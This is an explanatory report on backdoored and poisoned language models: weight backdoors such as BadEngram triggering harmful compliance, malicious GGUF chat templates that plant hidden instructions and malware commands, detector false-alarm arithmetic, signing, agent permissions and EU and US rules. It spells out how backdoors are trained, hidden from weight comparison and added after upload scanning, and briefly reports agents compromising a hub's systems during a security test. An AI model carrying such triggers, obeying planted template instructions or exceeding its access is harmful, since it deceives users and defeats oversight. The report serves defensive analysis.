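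The planted command fetched a script from a web address. Whoever controlled that address could change the script months later without modifying the model, so even an auditor who recovered the exact command would not know what it would eventually do.

Others have reported similar training requirements. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a model that behaves as if its instructions told it to favor one internet domain. Used as a phishing filter, it classifies every email from that domain as safe. Training it took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports planting the same backdoor in five major open models, with one small fine-tune for each. It also discusses triggers that are concepts, which are harder to train than fixed strings.

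Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, backdoored a much larger model through a part that a hub might not think to check. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released in August 2026, has 176 billion parameters, about 51 billion of which form a memory table. The model looks up short sequences of tokens in this table and adds what it finds to the numbers passing through the network. In simplified form,

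added signal = α × W e,

where e is the retrieved entry, W is a learned matrix, and α is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the context. The researchers left the table and the main network unchanged. They trained only the parameters that process the retrieved entries, which make up 0.019% of the model.

With the trigger, the model complied with 47.8% of harmful requests in one test set and 64.0% in another. Without it, the rates were 0.9% and 0%. These rates are hard to compare with those of most other jailbreak backdoors, because Fogel and colleagues counted only replies with harmful content, a stricter standard than the absence of refusal words. The backdoored model answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original. A defender who compared only the main network and the memory table with the official release would have found no difference.

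Companies that avoid strangers' models may still train on strangers' data. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray*, Microsoft's November 2026 analysis of attacks on coding agents, that poisoned datasets, like poisoned checkpoints, can lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's computer.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

All of these backdoors were demonstrations. Criminals have attacked people through model hubs, but in the cases documented so far they hid the attack outside the weights. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all of Hugging Face's public models on 26 November and found five malicious ones from two sources, with 2,428 downloads in total. The number of victims may be lower, because one person can download a file several times.

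All five models were in GGUF, a common format for running models on a personal computer. A GGUF file contains a chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. An attacker who changes the template can add instructions that the user never sees. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* had already tested this method on 18 open models.

One account, Mir2k, attached a Windows remote-control program to the end of two model files, in a section that model-loading software does not read. Days later, it rewrote the templates so that the models would start each answer by giving the user a command to run that unpacked and started the program. Checking the templates at upload would have missed this later change, so a hub has to check a model again whenever its files change.

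When the user's message contained a trigger phrase, the other attacker's templates inserted a fake instruction telling an agent to download and run a script. To the user, this would look just like a backdoor in the weights, but it is much easier to find because anyone who opens the template can read it. Düzgün's tool can also rebuild a clean file without changing the weights.

Other attackers have not supplied a working model. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports on fake models that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer, including one of the most popular, which contained no neural network.

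Neither Düzgün nor Antipov describes a malicious backdoor in a model's weights, and the edited model that Mithril Security uploaded in 2023 was a demonstration. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Düzgün scanned for suspicious templates and hidden bytes, which would have missed Lazarus and every other backdoor that exists only in the weights. Criminals may also have had no reason to tamper with weights, since rewriting a template takes no training. If hubs start checking templates routinely, changing the weights will become more attractive.

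### How much an alarm tells a hub

Suppose that one checkpoint in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a hub scans 100,000 checkpoints with the purpose-built Lazarus detector, which caught 91.4% of edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. It will catch about 91 of the 100 backdoored checkpoints and flag about 9,700 of the 99,900 clean ones. The share of alarms that are real is

91 / (91 + 9,700) ≈ 0.9%.

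An alarm multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.914/0.097, or about 9.4, but the odds started at 1 to 999, so a backdoor remains unlikely. An alarm would be much more likely to be right for a model that already looked suspicious, such as an anonymous upload with unexplained changes to its weights. If one in ten such models had a backdoor, about half of the alarms would be real.

Investigating alarms could take much more work than scanning. In a batch of 1,000 checkpoints, the detector would raise about 98 alarms, about one of them real. If people spent 48 hours on each alarm, as the auditors in the sandbagging game spent on each model, they would need about 4,700 hours to find one backdoor. Meanwhile, the hub would have to decide whether to warn users about the flagged uploads, about 97 of which would have no backdoor.

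A hub could instead have an AI agent examine only the flagged models. The table uses the results for GPT-6 Astra from the Lazarus audit. The table's last row assumes that the two methods' errors are independent.

| Method | Backdoors caught, out of 100 | Clean models flagged, out of 99,900 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built detector | 91 | 9,700 | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73 | 970 | 7% |
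| Detector, then GPT-6 Astra | 67 | 94 | 41% |

The combination also needs about a tenth as many AI audits as sending every model to GPT-6 Astra. But 41% is probably too optimistic, because an unusually large weight in a clean model could cause both methods to err. All three rows assume that attackers use Lazarus and make no effort to hide it.

Nobody knows how common backdoored checkpoints are. Düzgün's five malicious files amount to about one in 650,000 models. If backdoors in weights were equally rare, the purpose-built detector would raise about 70,000 false alarms for each backdoor it caught.

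The false-positive rate is uncertain too. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the company's research as groundwork for a practical scanner. That scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. To find the highest false-positive rate f that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence, solve

(1 − f)^13 = 0.05,

which gives f ≈ 0.21. For half of all alarms to be real when one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, the false-positive rate has to be about 0.1% or lower. Showing that with the same confidence would take about 3,000 clean models without a single false alarm.

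A negative result is useful, but mainly because backdoors were assumed to be rare. If one in 1,000 models has a backdoor, the chance falls to about one in 10,500 for a model that passes the purpose-built detector. For a regulator approving a single model for a hospital or a weapons system, that starting estimate matters more than the scan, and there is little evidence to base it on.

### Open and closed weights

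When a model is released openly, anyone can inspect its weights for backdoors, compare a copy with the model it is said to come from, and publish a repaired version. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original helped auditors discover hidden behaviors. Defenders can also rescan old checkpoints when better detectors become available.

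Nobody can recall the copies of a model that has been openly released. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled the five models, but one copy stayed available on Ollama, another source of downloadable models. A repaired version helps only the users who hear about it and switch. Open release also passes the work of checking to people who may not be able to do it. In *Pillar Security Discovers ‘BadEngram’* (IT Business Net, 2026), Ariel Fogel, one of the BadEngram researchers, says that open-weight models give organizations "sovereignty" but also make them responsible for validating what they deploy.

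With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and customers can only send it prompts. Outsiders cannot circulate an altered copy unless they steal the weights or break into the developer's systems. If the developer finds a backdoor, it can replace the model for every customer at once. This is an advantage over open release, where each user has to replace their own copy.

Closed models are also vulnerable, since their developers train on web text that can include poisoned pages. Zeng and colleagues warn that an employee with write access could alter the weights before deployment. They recommend treating weights like code, auditing them before release and monitoring later updates, but customers have to trust the developer to do this. Sending more prompts cannot fully replace access to the weights, because the signature backdoor described by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues is provably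 undetectable to anyone who can only query the model.

A developer can let outside auditors examine and train a model without publishing it. The auditors can then do some of the checking that open release allows, but there are far fewer of them, and the developer chooses them.

Much of the added risk from open release comes from third-party copies, and a user can avoid that part by downloading the official version. This does not help if the original developer planted a backdoor or trained on poisoned data, but customers of closed models face that risk too.

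### Signatures

Some protections don't require finding a backdoor. A publisher can digitally sign the hashes of all the files in a release, and the user's software can check them before loading the model. This exposes any change made after signing.

Fogel and colleagues built such a check for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It accepted the original checkpoint and rejected the backdoored one. They acknowledge that it would also have accepted a model that already had a backdoor when the publisher signed it. A signature only proves who released a file and that nobody has changed it since.

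The publisher should sign the model, even if the hub does too, because an attacker may break into the hub. Zeng and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems during an internal security test. They don't say that the agents altered any models. But an intruder who could replace a model might also be able to replace the hash displayed next to it, and could not produce a matching signature without the publisher's secret key.

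Signatures are less useful for altered copies, because the signature on a quantized model only shows who quantized it. But quantization can often be repeated exactly, so a hub could quantize the official weights with the same software and settings and check that the files match. Fine-tuning is harder to verify this way because the hub would need the training data and the computing power, and small hardware differences can change the result.

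Verifying the process would not be enough if the training data were poisoned, so a developer also needs to record where the data came from, keep the exact version used, and restrict who can change it. These records do not stop a poisoned web page from getting in, but they make it possible to trace the poison later and identify other models trained on it. Microsoft argues that language models need protection against tampering throughout development and deployment.

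### Limiting what a backdoor can do

A company can also assume that its model may have a backdoor and limit the damage it could do. If the coding agent with the backdoor to wipe the backups on 1 March 2027 has no permission to delete them, the trigger still works but the command fails. Zeng and colleagues likewise argue that, with Lazarus, the agent's permissions limit the damage more than the size of the edit does.

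They advise users to keep credentials and production systems out of an agent's reach unless it needs them, log its commands and network connections, and require approval before it runs commands or sends data out. ProjectDiscovery's attack would have failed if the agent had been unable to read the credentials or someone had rejected the download. Blocking unfamiliar websites might not have stopped it, because the script was on GitHub, which many programmers use every day.

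These measures require work for as long as the agent is in use. If an agent proposes 200 actions a day and a person needs 15 seconds to judge each one, reviewing them takes 50 minutes a day. Reviewers who see thousands of harmless commands may start to approve commands without reading them. A company can reduce this work by requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo, but it has to identify those actions correctly.

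Permissions and approvals do little against a backdoor that causes harm through the model's answers. A phishing filter can pass one attacker's emails without special access, and a coding model can insert a subtle security flaw within its permissions. A user who trusts the model may also readily run a harmful command, which is what Mir2k's templates relied on. Here the company needs an independent check on the output, such as a second filter or a security review of the code.

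Zeng and colleagues also recommend that hubs and vendors have AI agents audit every model they host or ship, compare each copy with the model its uploader names as its source, and show its origin and audit status before anyone can download it. Naming the source model takes an honest uploader almost no effort and makes the hub's comparison much easier. Zeng and colleagues say hubs and vendors should tell users that a model may be unsafe even if it passed an audit, and they warn users not to treat a model's popularity as evidence that it is safe.

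### What governments require and test

The European Union's AI Act mentions these attacks directly in Article 15, which requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to be resilient against attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and pretrained components. These requirements were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months.

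The article does not require proof that a model has no backdoor, which no provider could supply, and it leaves open how much testing is enough. A company that builds a hiring tool on a downloaded model is responsible for the finished system, so it has a legal reason to ask where the model came from, even if the uploader has no such duty.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful ones, which it classes as posing systemic risk, must protect the models and the infrastructure they run on against cyberattacks. But under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies another developer's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. ProjectDiscovery's $8 fine-tune and an edit to seven neurons both fall far below that threshold. Although compute is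 a reasonable measure of how much a modification adds to a model's abilities, it is a poor measure of whether the modification could contain a backdoor.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, to assess the risks of using AI from rival countries, including possible backdoors. The center evaluated three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported in September 2025 that agents built on the most secure of them were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

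Obeying malicious instructions is a serious weakness, but it is different from a backdoor. The testers wrote the instructions themselves and measured how often the models obeyed, whereas testing for a backdoor means looking for a trigger that only the attacker knows. NIST has tested backdoor detection tools through TrojAI, and in the October 2024 round none did much better than guessing.
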